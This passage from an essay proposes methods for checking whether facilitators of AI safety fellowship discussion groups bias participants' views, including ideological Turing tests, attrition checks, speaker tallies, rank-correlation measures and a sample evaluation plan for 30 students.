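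The newest experiments use AI facilitators. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), Parisi, Thain and colleagues had groups of three divide real money between charities after five-minute text chats. In the larger of two studies, with 225 groups, one charity received up to 5.5 percentage points less when an AI system led the chat than when nobody did, although the system had no instruction to favour a cause. Transcripts suggested that it gave unusual proposals extra weight by repeating them in its summaries. Participants preferred having a facilitator and often praised it for including everyone, but speaking turns were no more equal than without one. The researchers hadn't planned to analyse individual charities, so the size of the shift is uncertain. Still, a human facilitator who summarises could make the same mistake, and asking participants whether they felt included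 wouldn't reveal it.

None of these settings is much like a seven-week student group. The Yale students had to choose between two options within minutes, understood coursework well, and had no particular reason to trust their moderator. Fellowship participants don't have to decide anything, and they often know little about the subject. Their facilitator spends about 14 hours with them, chooses or inherits the readings, and may become a friend. That gives a facilitator more opportunity to influence people than three scripted statements did, but participants also have weeks to read other things and change their minds back. The Yale result is good evidence that a leader's brief remarks can change a vote, but very weak evidence about how much a fellowship changes beliefs. Newig's findings about short, technical processes fit a fellowship fairly well, though students who apply for a course on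 AI safety are very different from people chosen by lot.

### Better signs of openness

Participants who have had an open discussion should be able to argue for the side they reject. An organizer can check this with what is sometimes called an ideological Turing test. People who are worried about AI spend ten minutes writing the best case that the danger is exaggerated, and sceptics write the best case for worry. Someone types up the texts and mixes them with texts of the same length by people who really hold each view, and a judge guesses which are genuine. If the judge can't tell, the participants have learned more than a caricature of their opponents. Facilitators should take the test too, and everyone should write in the room, because a chatbot could do the exercise for them at home. Some people will fail because they write badly under pressure, so the results are more useful for a whole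 cohort than for an individual.

Organizers can also check whether sceptics stay. If participants write the same made-up code word on their slips throughout the course, organizers can see which words from the first week are missing from the last. Those words belong to people who left or were absent. Using the first week's estimates of the risk, organizers can check whether people who gave low estimates were more likely to be missing than those who gave high ones, without learning who they were. A sceptic may have left for an unrelated reason, such as a clashing lecture, so someone who isn't a facilitator should send everyone who leaves a short message asking why.

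An observer can record who speaks using a pencil and a list of seats. Noting the speaker every 30 seconds produces 80 marks in a 40-minute discussion. If the facilitator of a group of seven gets 25 of them, one person has taken nearly a third of the time. It also helps to note separately whom the facilitator challenges, because speaking time alone doesn't show whether the discussion was open. Six people could have equal time and spend all of it agreeing, or the only doubter could get a lot of time because she has to answer everybody else. An observer may make people more guarded, and a recording certainly would.

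Comparing how much participants' views differ before and after the course is informative, but the results are easy to misread. *Deliberative Distortions?* describes three unwelcome effects of discussion: people can converge on the same attitude, a group can become more extreme in the direction it already leaned, or people can move towards the views of members with more social advantages. In a fellowship, organizers should also check for movement towards the facilitator's views.

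Convergence alone doesn't prove that anyone applied pressure. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) compared participants in two large online deliberations, about the metaverse and generative AI, with people who only answered the survey twice. Views also became less spread out among the people who had no discussion. Participants' views converged on some questions and moved apart on others.

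Goyal and colleagues therefore also measured whether people changed places. Suppose five participants estimate the chance of a catastrophe before and after a course:

| Participant | Before | After, if the order stays the same | After, if the order changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 12% | 30% |
| B | 10% | 15% | 12% |
| C | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| D | 40% | 30% | 15% |
| E | 60% | 40% | 20% |

Both outcomes contain the same five numbers, so they have the same average and spread. In the first, everyone has kept their place in the order and just drifted towards the middle, as people might if they were conforming. In the second, the order has changed and D is now less worried than A, which looks more like people reacting to particular arguments. Kendall's tau, a measure of rank correlation, distinguishes the two. It is the number of pairs that keep their order minus the number that swap, divided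 by the total number of pairs. All ten pairs keep their order in the first outcome, so tau is 1. Five keep it and five swap in the second, so tau is 0.

Tau was lower among people who deliberated than among the survey-only groups on 97% of questions in one event and 93% in the other. The comparison is essential because people also change places when they answer carelessly.

People can change their opinions a lot in a poor discussion. In *Small Differences that Matter*, Baccaro, Bächtiger and Deville (2014) tested three formats for discussing foreigners' political rights in Geneva. Opinions changed most when participants didn't have to take a position at the start. But in that format, participants learned nothing measurable, the discussion was poor, and the group's influence was strongest. An organizer should therefore check whether anyone can explain why they changed their mind before treating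 the change as a success.

Participants have to report pressure themselves. DemocracyNext's *Sample Assembly Member questionnaire for Evaluation* includes a ready-made question for rating facilitators from 0 (completely neutral) to 10 (biased). Students tend to approve of whatever their own leader does, so a fellowship also needs questions about specific experiences, such as "Did you keep a doubt to yourself, and why?" and "Did you think anything you said might affect what the organizers recommend you for?" Someone outside the committee should collect the answers after the organizers have made their recommendations, and pass on only the combined results for the whole course, because everyone in a group of six would recognise the answers of the only member who works in machine learning.

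### An evaluation plan for 30 students

Suppose 30 participants start a course in five groups of six, and 20 finish. Before the course starts, the facilitators seal their own written estimates of the risk in an envelope. The organizers assign participants to facilitators at random, as far as timetables allow. Spada and Vreeland recommend similar precautions, including moderators with different views. The lecturer or graduate student who handles complaints could run the evaluation, which would take each participant about half an hour in total.

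| Check | When | What the group could detect |
|---|---|---|
| Risk estimates, matched by code word | Weeks 1 and 7 | An average change of about 9 percentage points |
| The same question to 20 applicants who didn't get a place | Weeks 1 and 7 | A change about 13 points larger than theirs |
| First estimates of people who left | Week 7 | Eight of the ten most sceptical leaving, against two of the ten most worried |
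| Twelve texts arguing the other side, mixed with twelve genuine ones | Week 7 | A judge who identifies at least 17 of the 24 |
| Tally of speakers and challenges | Weeks 2 and 5 | Obvious imbalance in those two sessions |
| Anonymous questions about pressure | After recommendations | A common problem, but perhaps not a rare one |

The figures for risk estimates assume that individual changes have a standard deviation of 15 points and that the organizers want an 80% chance of detecting a real change at the usual 5% significance level. Matching each person's forms by code word lets organizers detect much smaller changes. With the UBC numbers and unmatched forms, the true change would have had to be about 1.1 points on the five-point scale for the same chance of detection. If 20 people complete matched forms and their changes have a standard deviation of one point, a true change of about 0.6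 points is enough.

The applicants without places serve as a comparison group, because people's answers drift even without a course. They aren't a perfect comparison if the organizers turned them away for being less keen, so it would be better to assign places by lot among applicants of similar quality. Some will ignore the second form, and a free dinner is a reasonable incentive to fill it in.

Comparing who leaves is a weak check when the groups are small. If five of the ten most sceptical participants left and only two of the ten most worried did, the organizers ought to be concerned, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance about a third of the time. The participants' reasons for leaving would be more informative than the number who left. Similarly, if none of 20 respondents reports pressure, the true rate among students like them could still be as high as about 14%. A single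 detailed complaint deserves attention regardless of the percentages.

A judge who guessed at random would identify 17 or more of the 24 texts only about 3% of the time. If the judge does that well, the group should spend longer on objections in the next course and find a better opposing text. Agreeing on such responses in advance helps because organizers who have just finished a tiring term will be tempted to explain away the results.

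One group of 30 is too small to detect a facilitator effect as large as the one at Yale. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing 17% from 37.5%, organizers would need about 70 students under each kind of facilitator, and more to account for students influencing one another. About ten groups of this size would have to pool their slips, which Kairos could arrange.

Organizers could test whether facilitators' opinions sway participants without misleading anyone with biased scripts. Each facilitator could tell participants about the study and toss a coin to decide whether to give an opinion before or after the second vote. If participants' estimates move closer to the facilitator's when the opinion comes first, the organizers will know roughly how much hearing it sways people, and can decide whether facilitators should wait until after the vote to share their opinions.
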